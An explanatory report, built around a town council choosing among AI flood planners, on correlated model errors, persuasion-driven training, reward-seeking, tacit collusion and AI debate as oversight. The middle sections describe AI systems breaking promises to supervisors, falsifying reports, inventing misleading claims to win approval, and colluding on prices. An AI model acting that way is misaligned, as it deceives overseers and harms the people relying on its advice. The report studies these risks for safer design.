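### How many independent sources a group of models is worth

Error correlation, written r, measures how far two models go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose the council averages n equally reliable estimates of what the wall will cost, and every pair has error correlation r. The variance of the average's error (a measure of how widely it scatters) is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance for a single estimate. For independent estimates, it would be 1/n times. So n correlated estimates are worth as much as

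n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, trace this effective number to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. With r = 0.5, three estimates count as 1.5 and ten as 1.8. No number of them ever counts as more than 2, because the formula levels off at 1/r.

The effective number measures what the council gains by averaging, but it doesn't show how often all the planners miss the same option. In the example with the manuals, r is 0.58. Three other planners with the same miss rate and the same correlation between every pair could all miss the option together anywhere from 12.5 to 21 per cent of the time.

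Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models fail at once. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed together on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that a standard statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicts. The 5.2 per cent represents only 17 problems, so the true ratio is uncertain. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, every model tested failed on the same 12.7 per cent. Anyone who picks one of the models' answers to those questions, whether by vote or by judgement, is certain to be wrong.

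Correlated errors also limit how accurate a vote can be, even when the models don't all fail at once. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives a formula for the error that remains however many models vote. If each model answers true-or-false questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and half the variation in their performance comes from a difficulty they all share, even the best way of combining an unlimited number of answers is wrong about 12 per cent of the time. If the models' errors were independent, that figure would fall to zero.

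### Questions with a known answer

The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the survey measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if each model had picked a wrong option at random. On the 349-model leaderboard it was 42 per cent, compared with 13.

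Random picking is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Comparing different kinds of pairs is more informative. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed in their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two average ones. A council that buys the best planner from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

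Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which comes closer to the problem of an option that no planner lists. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview, but with language models about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20 per cent figure is an upper limit on the harm.

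Raw agreement between good models is misleading, since two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that corrects for this. It takes the probability that two models give the same answer, subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, and divides the difference by its largest possible value. On this measure too, models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, which is a reason to choose critics from another model family.

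Newer models share errors as well. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, pick the better answer in 400 pairs with a known verdict. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of five much weaker open models, which were right about two-thirds of the time, had a correlation of only 0.20.

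Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of this. Suppose 3 per cent of its verdicts are wrong. Judges who seem to err 8 per cent of the time, and whose real errors are independent, would still show a correlation of about 0.36, because they would all be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but they used the weaker models, which make so many real mistakes that a few bad labels have little effect on the correlation.

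There are also exceptions among the leading models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models' scores on 62 tasks. The scores of eight of the models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. Those of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of 0.12 with each other, and their correlations with the other eight were almost as low. A council can't infer from the companies' names whether their models are independent. It has to test the particular models on problems like its own.

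### Forecasts and rough estimates

A flood plan also depends on forecasts, such as how high the river will rise. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

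The conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so every surprising outcome pushes all the errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who know nothing and independently pick random numbers around 50 per cent would have errors with a correlation of 0.86, if their numbers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and half the questions resolve as yes. The effective number of 1.2 correctly measures how little the council would gain by averaging the three forecasts, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't show that the models reach their forecasts in similar ways. Spiro's better evidence for a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average.

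Spiro's models are also old. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) evaluates four Claude models and two Qwen models on more than 2,000 prediction-market events. The correlation between models' squared errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events, which could not have been in that data. The increase is probably because the models all hedge in the same way when they lack information. Surprising outcomes also inflate both correlations, but the increase matters for planning, which mostly concerns future events.

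Fortuna and Bertalanič studied rough estimates of quantities, such as a planner's estimate of the cost of a wall. They asked 15 open models, which are small by current standards, 529 questions, hundreds of times each. Errors in answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers are equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones, and averaging thirty reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7 per cent. Errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of those are equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

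When copies of a model discussed their estimates, the spread between the estimates shrank by 93 per cent, but the error they shared didn't change. A council watching that discussion would see the planners agree on a price for the wall, but the price would be about as wrong as before.

### Why a pooled list can help where a vote does not

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent, because the weaker models outnumbered the best one and tended to be wrong together. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

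That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because fifteen people guessing at random would include the right answer on 98.7 per cent of four-option questions. But the guessers would usually name all four options between them, which wouldn't narrow the choice. The models' errors tend to fall on the same tempting option, so their combined answers often cut four options to two or three, nearly always including the right one. A vote discards the right answer whenever most models miss it, but someone who checks the shortlist against the law can still find it.

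The same applies to the council. If the planners vote, four that propose walls will outvote one that proposes the upstream fields, but if their proposals are pooled, the fields stay on the list. The council then has to recognize the better plan, and software may not be able to do that for it. Chen tried several ways of training or instructing a program to pick the right model for each question, and none did appreciably better than always using the single best model.

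Pooling also changes which planners are worth consulting. Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is best if the models' errors are independent, but not necessarily if the errors are correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding the five weaker ones raised this to 3.8. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for a vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Weak members can make a vote less accurate, but when planners are listing options, a weak planner's bad ideas mostly just take the council time to read, and its list might be the only one that includes the fields. A strong planner can also be worth more for its differences than for its accuracy. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), an analysis of a forecasting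 tournament, Grok 4 was third in accuracy but was the hardest model to replace in the best combination, because its forecasts were the least like the others'.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, make a philosophical case for teams of AI agents. They draw on models of scientific communities in which people with different methods search more of the possible solutions, and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, than a group of similar experts. They acknowledge that today's multi-agent systems are less diverse than the teams they have in mind.

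### Open-ended answers

Researchers study whether models would come up with the same plans by comparing their answers to requests with no single right answer, because tests with an answer key can't show this. The researchers disagree about what the comparisons show.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers from more than 70 models to 100 such requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored pairs for similarity, with 1 for identical meaning. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

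Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are the wrong comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a length, so they score as similar even if their ideas have nothing in common. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that answers to the same request with clearly different ideas score about 0.7, and that between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs score above 0.8. The share above 0.8 is two to three times as high among Jiang and colleagues' pairs, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

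Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. A sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver each appeared in 14 to 18 per cent, and the other images were rarer. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers gave several metaphors. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in those answers. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 per cent used the river. A council that asks each planner for its one best plan may get the most common plan every time, while asking for ten plans might bring out some of the rarer ones.

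Changing the prompt makes answers somewhat less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors on twelve topics. Some prompts told the models to avoid whatever most language models would write, or to answer as a poet who dislikes clichés. With these prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers the researchers could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this could be due to chance. The prompts shifted answers from the most common idea to less common ones, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

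None of this shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river is an old metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) do compare models with people, though on different tasks. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. One test is to think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork. The models' answers were about as original as people's when judged one at a time, but they were much more similar to one another. The average distance between two models' answers (1 minus their similarity) was 0.46, compared with 0.74 between two people's. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distances were 0.71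 and 0.85, so the models' shared style explains part of the gap but not all of it. A prompt that demanded bold, original answers and promised 200 dollars for the top score raised the models' distance to 0.58. On this evidence, seven people would give the council a wider range of ideas than seven models.

The range may also be shrinking. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on the unusual-uses test and Jiang and colleagues' 100 real requests. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 for the earliest releases to below 0.40 for the latest. On the requests, which are more like a council's, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. Patel and colleagues didn't count ideas, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here too, because models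 that had only settled on a common format would also score as more alike.

### Where the likeness comes from

Researchers have proposed several reasons why separately trained models are similar, but have tested few of them. Spiro points to shared data, since all the large developers train on much the same public internet. If most writing about floods concerns flood walls, so will most of the flood material in every model's training data. Jiang and colleagues add that developers may train on text that other models wrote.

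Another possible cause of correlated errors is training on human feedback. If raters everywhere like the same confident, tidy, moderate answer, models from different companies will learn to give it. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of this by fine-tuning three small open models with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This counts against preference training as the whole explanation, although the experiment is a poor substitute for the feedback training that a leading developer does.

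The most direct route is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student picks up the teacher's mistakes and habits along with its skills. Two planners from rival companies could then be teacher and student, or two students of the same teacher, without the council knowing. Patel and colleagues compared only models from different providers, to avoid resemblances within a model family, but acknowledge that they can't see links of this kind. Kim and colleagues found a suspicious pair on Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

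Even planners with no data or teacher in common could fail together, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Designers of critical software had proposed running several versions of a program, each written by a different team, and following the majority, on the theory that different teams would make different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without collaborating, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were very reliable on their own, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more often than if their errors had been independent, and eight versions failed together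 on two of them. Several students had made mistakes at the same difficult points in the problem.

Difficulty may not fully explain the correlation between language models. Hossain and colleagues used weaker models' results to estimate how hard each pair of answers was, and adjusting for this didn't change the correlation between leading models on their main test. But weaker models' results may be a poor guide to what is hard for leading models.

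### Shared goals and shared omissions

Planners can agree on every fact and still all prefer to build something. This kind of shared bias violates the convex hull condition, and accuracy tests can't detect it because nobody has made a factual error.

One way to test for shared leanings is to give each planner pairs of plans that the council considers equally good, one with building work and one without, and see which plan the planner recommends. Researchers have studied such leanings much less than shared errors of fact.

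Shared omissions are even harder to study, because when no model lists an option, there is no wrong answer to mark. The Colombian law test gives slight evidence of them. All 15 models missed the same five questions, and the right answer to two of these was "both" or "none of the above". Manrique and colleagues observe that models tend to pick a concrete, plausible option instead. AI planners with the same tendency might be slow to suggest that a council combine two plans or build nothing.

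A large overlap between the planners' lists can mislead the council into thinking it has seen almost every option. Suppose two planners each list ten options and eight appear on both lists. Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their formula would put the total here at 10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5 options, of which the council has already seen 12. But the formula assumes that the two catches are independent. If both planners learned from the same manuals, they will list the same options and miss the same ones, so the overlap will be large even if both lists leave out many options.

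To learn what the planners leave out, the council needs a list of options that doesn't come from them. Engineers and residents have already worked out the good options for some past floods, in this town or others. The council could describe a few of these floods to each planner and ask for a full list of options. The most important result is how many of the good options appear on no planner's list. The council would have to choose floods that are unlikely to be in the models' training data, because otherwise the models might just repeat what people decided.

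## What proposers learn when they compete to be chosen

Tests on past floods would show which options the planners overlook today, but not how the planners will change if developers keep training them on customers' choices. A planner could learn from the council's votes which plans serve the town, or it could learn which descriptions win votes.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler asks when an adviser has a reason to manipulate its client. Suppose the wall is worth 0.55 to the town and the upstream fields 0.7, and both are on the list. The council picks the wall 30 per cent of the time if the wall's planner mentions the forty years of maintenance, and 50 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A planner that earns a point for every win gains by leaving the maintenance out. A planner rewarded with the value of whatever the council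 picks averages 0.655 if it mentions the maintenance and 0.625 if it doesn't, so it does better by being honest.

Rewarding results this way doesn't rule out manipulation. A planner that wrongly valued the wall at 0.8 would expect a better result from hiding the bill. Drexler proposes scoring each plan as if the council had already accepted it. The wall then earns 0.55 under either description, and the planner gains nothing by winning the council over. But Drexler warns that competition may favour advisers that work "for seduction rather than value".

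### Training on what people pick

In the simplest kind of training on selection, a model writes several versions of a proposal, a chooser picks one, and the developer discards the rest and trains the model to write more like the winner. The training doesn't take into account why the winner was chosen, so any feature that winners share becomes more common, whether it is a clear budget, a compliment to the council or the omission of maintenance costs.

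A small advantage can make an omission common, even if nobody intends it. Suppose 10 per cent of the planner's drafts leave out the maintenance bill, and such a draft beats one that includes it 55 per cent of the time. If the developer pairs drafts at random and the model copies the winners exactly, the share of drafts without the bill rises to 10.9 per cent after one round and passes half after 23. If the council checked for the bill and marked down drafts without it, the same training would make the omission rarer. The result therefore depends heavily on what the chooser can detect before choosing.

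In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran this kind of training on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

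| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading or false messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

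The models had instructions to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

Some of these increases are too small to rely on. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times. For Llama's sales pitches, the three results ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent before training and from 2.5 to 2.7 per cent after it, so the difference could be due to variation between checks. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts is far too large to explain that way. Llama's false posts became rarer, however, so winning an audience doesn't always favour falsehood. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but false claims in campaign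 statements did not change on average.

The gains in persuasion carried over to real people. In El and Zou's test with pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same rate as the simulated audience's. In all three tasks, the model described something it was given, so the experiment shows how a planner might come to misdescribe a wall, but not whether it would also drop the fields from its list.

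### Learning what the judge rewards

A model might also learn to infer what its judge will reward and supply it. This is hard to detect because, as long as the judge rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims for high marks behaves exactly like one that aims to help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An automated grader scores the model's work during such a run.

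The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. According to one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't complete the task without breaking that promise. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

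Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

None of these versions was a finished product, and an automated grader differs from a town council in many ways. But if planners learned to track the council's approval as closely, their good behaviour in a trial would be weak evidence of how they would behave once the council stopped looking. The 9 per cent figure is more encouraging. Even a model that acts mainly to get high marks may keep its word if it predicts that its judge can recognize honesty and will reward it.

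### What people look for in an adviser

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether a planner wins by telling people what they want to hear, and found a more complicated result. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the decision that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same decision for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's own values for the opposite decision. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take a promotion because the extra money would help them care for their children.

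When participants chose which adviser to ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the one that matched their reasons but not their decision 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both 31 per cent of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative in terms they care about. But the team inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may actually have agreed with the adviser classed as opposing their decision.

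If councils choose in the same way, training a planner on their choices might teach it to argue for whatever it proposes in the language of their values, without necessarily teaching it to agree with them. That is useful to a planner with a leaning of its own. For example, it could defend either building a wall or flooding the fields by saying that the plan keeps neighbours together because nobody has to move.

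When participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, they no longer preferred the third adviser, and no other was reliably ahead. They also became more reluctant to use any of the advisers as the AI's role grew. They refused all three 12 per cent of the time for a consultation, 27 per cent for drafting a message and 38 per cent for acting on their behalf.

### Exaggerating to cancel out a second opinion

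A planner can also adjust its advice to what it expects the council to hear elsewhere. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who knows that the client may also ask a widely available AI assistant. The adviser can check what the same assistant recommends. The client treats every recommendation as honest but imprecise, and settles on a weighted average of them and her own first estimate.

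Suppose the council thinks 20 million dollars is the right amount to spend, and so does the assistant, but the planner wants the council to spend 30 million. The council gives equal weight to everything it considers. Write m for the council's own estimate, s for the assistant's, r for the planner's target and p for the probability that the council consults the assistant. The planner's best recommendation is then

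r + (r − m) + (r − s) × 4p/(9 − 5p).

If the council never consults the assistant, the planner recommends 40 million, and the average of 20 and 40 is 30. If the council always consults it, the planner recommends 50 million, and the average of 20, 50 and 20 is again 30. The second opinion leaves the average unchanged and makes the planner exaggerate more.

Not knowing whether the council will ask the assistant makes it slightly harder for the planner to get the figure it wants. If p is 0.6, the planner recommends 44 million, and the council settles on 28 million when it has asked the assistant and 32 million when it hasn't. The average is still 29.6 million. The council would benefit much more if it stopped taking the planner's figure at face value, but the model rules this out. Liu and Sinchaisri also show that an adviser distorts less when moving away from a reference figure carries some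 penalty for the adviser. A council could impose such a penalty by checking estimates against what similar works cost elsewhere.

The distortion can also help the client, because an honest adviser who knows that the assistant is wrong will exaggerate in the other direction to bring her closer to the truth. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a crude version of this on 69 people who made forecasts for an imaginary city. Given two AI recommendations, participants put 35 per cent weight on their own estimate, 37 per cent on the first AI and 28 per cent on the second, which is close to the equal weights in the example. When the first AI's advice offset the second one's error, participants' own errors averaged 24.9 instead of 30.3, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

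### Drexler's conditions against collusion

Planners might also do better by not competing very hard. If each adds 5 million dollars to the price of its wall, or keeps quiet about the weak points in the others' plans, the council gets little benefit from having several planners.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a chapter of the 2019 report, Drexler sets out when collusion is likely. It is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and their histories and goals more varied, and it is hardest if one defector can ruin the scheme. Restricting communication helps prevent collusion. So does making each decision a one-off, because a system with no record of the last round can't reward or punish anyone for it. Systems that know little about their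 own situation will also struggle to find a common plan. Drexler argues that the conditions that hinder collusion are practical because designers want most of them anyway. Several different proposers give better answers, critics catch errors, and a fixed model behaves more predictably than one that changes with experience.

To follow this advice, the council would send its question to each planner in a fresh session, without saying who else is competing or what happened last year. It would also pay critics from other developers for faults that they can prove. The upstream fields would then stay off the list only if every one of these systems stayed silent about them. If each did so 90 per cent of the time, five systems would all stay silent 59 per cent of the time, and twenty only 12 per cent. Like the figures for shared oversights, these assume that the systems act independently.

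The main objection is that very capable systems may not need to communicate in order to cooperate. Each could reason that the others face the same choice and will think about it the same way, so if it stays silent, they will too. If all of them gain more from silence than from defecting, they may find a way to cooperate that the designers didn't foresee. This is easiest for copies of the same model. Systems trained on much the same text also share a lot of knowledge, even if the council leaves information out of its question.

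Drexler argues that critics who dismiss the whole approach must show that every arrangement fails, whereas he needs only one that works. He would count copies of a model as a single source and give opposed roles to different models. It is also unclear why planners would share an interest against the town. A planner that favours walls and one that favours pumps may each have more to gain from exposing the other. This is a fair reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it doesn't show whether a council's own five planners are an arrangement that works. A scheme with only two AIs is especially vulnerable to collusion because each needs only one partner.

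### Evidence from pricing algorithms

The closest evidence comes from markets, where economists call coordination without an agreement tacit collusion. Suppose n planners equally share 10 million dollars of excess profit on each contract. A planner that undercuts the others takes nearly all of the 10 million once, but then the others cut their prices too and the excess profit disappears. If each contract is followed by another with probability δ, a planner that keeps its price high can expect 10/(n(1 − δ)) million dollars in total. Keeping prices high therefore pays if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two planners and 0.8 for five. It never pays on a one-off contract, which is the argument for Drexler's condition.

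In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. As *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts, the programs arrived at prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and both later returned to the high price. Economists disagree about how to interpret such results. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an argument that some of these patterns reflect imperfect exploration, in which the programs never properly tried lower prices. Buyers would pay too much under either explanation, but the remedy would differ, because better exploration would fix a failure to try lower prices.

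Real markets provide evidence too. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, profit margins on petrol in Germany rose where both stations in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that the early programs had limited practical importance because they needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models don't have these drawbacks. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on them quickly reach prices above the competitive level on their own, partly to avoid starting a price war. Innocent-looking phrases in the agents' instructions change prices substantially. The results extend to auctions, which are closer than pricing is to planners bidding for a council's approval.

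Proposers that collude can also produce a varied list of options. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models selling several products divided the market between them without being instructed to and without communicating directly. If planners did the same, one might propose only walls and another only pumps. The council would see different options, but nobody would be competing to design a better wall.

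Giving systems different roles is no guarantee either. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. A system that writes plans and another that arranges them on the page might similarly learn to exploit a council's biases.

These experiments support the objection that coordination needs no messages, but most were run under the conditions Drexler warns against. They usually involve two sellers who compete repeatedly and can see each other's prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that both theory and laboratory experiments find collusion harder to sustain with more firms. None of this work tests a single decision by many different systems with no memory. Retraining could undermine the no-memory condition without anyone noticing. If developers update their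 planners on which proposals won in a hundred towns, the planners can adapt to one another even though none of them remembers any particular town.

### Changing what the planners gain

Rewarding planners for later results instead of for being selected deals most directly with the incentive to mislead, but it requires scoring each plan as if the council had accepted it. If a planner earned the wall's value when the council picked the wall and nothing otherwise, the more persuasive description would still earn more. So the losing plans need scores too, and since nobody builds them, someone has to estimate how they would have turned out. Even if the wall is built, it may not face a serious flood for twenty years. The council could score earlier results, such as whether the first stretch cost what the planner said it would, but that rewards accuracy only about things that are quick to measure.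 As a stopgap, El and Zou suggest checking for misleading messages during training and suppressing them. They didn't test this, and they warn that such checks catch only the faults they are designed to detect.

Hiding the planners' identities would stop the council from favouring a familiar name and make it harder for planners to recognize each other, although a model's style might still identify it. But a council that doesn't know who wrote a plan can't hold past errors against its author. It could avoid this by revealing the names after the vote.

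Rotation lowers δ. If the same five planners meet again only one time in five, δ is 0.2, far below the 0.8 they would need to sustain high prices. Rotation doesn't stop developers from training planners to be selected, because a developer can learn from every town's votes whichever planners each town invites. It also achieves little if the planners on the rota run on a few underlying models. There seem to be no experiments with AI planners on either rotation or hidden identities.

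A payment for exposing a rival's fault has to exceed what a planner would earn by staying silent. With five planners and 10 million dollars of excess profit per contract, a planner that exposes the scheme gives up its 2 million share of this contract and its expected share of later ones. The total is 20 million if δ is 0.9 but only 2.5 million if δ is 0.2, so rotation greatly reduces the payment needed. The council should pay only for faults it can confirm, since a planner rewarded for every accusation would learn to make convincing accusations. Researchers have studied this measure more than the other three, mainly through debates between AI models.

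## Adversarial critics of each option

Suppose the planner offers the plain wall for 39 million dollars, and the council rewards a critic for every real fault it finds. The critic points out that the price leaves out 40 years of maintenance. The planner replies that the county maintains flood walls at its own expense. The critic answers that the county's agreement to do so expires in six years. The council checks the agreement, confirms the date and adds the cost of the remaining 34 years of maintenance to the price.

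The council settled this without knowing how to build a wall, because each reply narrowed the dispute until one document could decide it. The planner's right of reply matters as much as the critic's attack, because if the county had promised to pay forever, the critic's first point would have sounded just as damaging, and only the reply would have shown it was wrong.

### Who criticises whom

A single critic for the whole list holds every plan to the same standard, but any bias it has distorts the comparison. If it learned from the same engineering manuals as the planner, it may find the flaws in flooding fields more readily than the flaws in walls.

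If each plan has its own critic, the result depends on how good the critics are. Suppose the wall and the fields each have six serious faults. The wall's critic finds two and the fields' critic finds five, so the wall looks like a much better plan. The council can correct for this by having every critic attack every plan, but with three critics and three plans, it would have nine critiques to read instead of three.

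The planners could also criticise each other. Each has the expertise to do so and gains when a rival loses. But a planner gains most by attacking the rival most likely to win, so the best plan may receive the most criticism. With three or more planners, each may also leave it to the others to expose the favourite's flaws. The council would still need an outside critic to catch any bias that all the planners share.

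### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Most research on AI critics follows a proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the claim that in this zero-sum game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each AI does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

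"AI safety via debate" illustrates a debate between two AIs with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument down to a claim the judge can check. If both debaters are strong, that line is also evidence about the arguments they didn't make, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

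A critic can help a judge check much more than the judge could alone. Suppose the price of the wall is the sum of 1,024 items and the planner has inflated one of them. The planner states a subtotal for each half of the list, and the critic says which subtotal is false. The planner then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After ten rounds, one item is left for the council to check against a price list. Doubling the number of items would add only one round.

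Irving and colleagues use the same halving trick to count prime numbers. They also prove that a judge limited to calculations whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question can settle every problem in the class PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the same judge only checks one AI's answers, it can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

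"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose the pixels. The agents couldn't fake a pixel, whereas a planner can invent a maintenance cost.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

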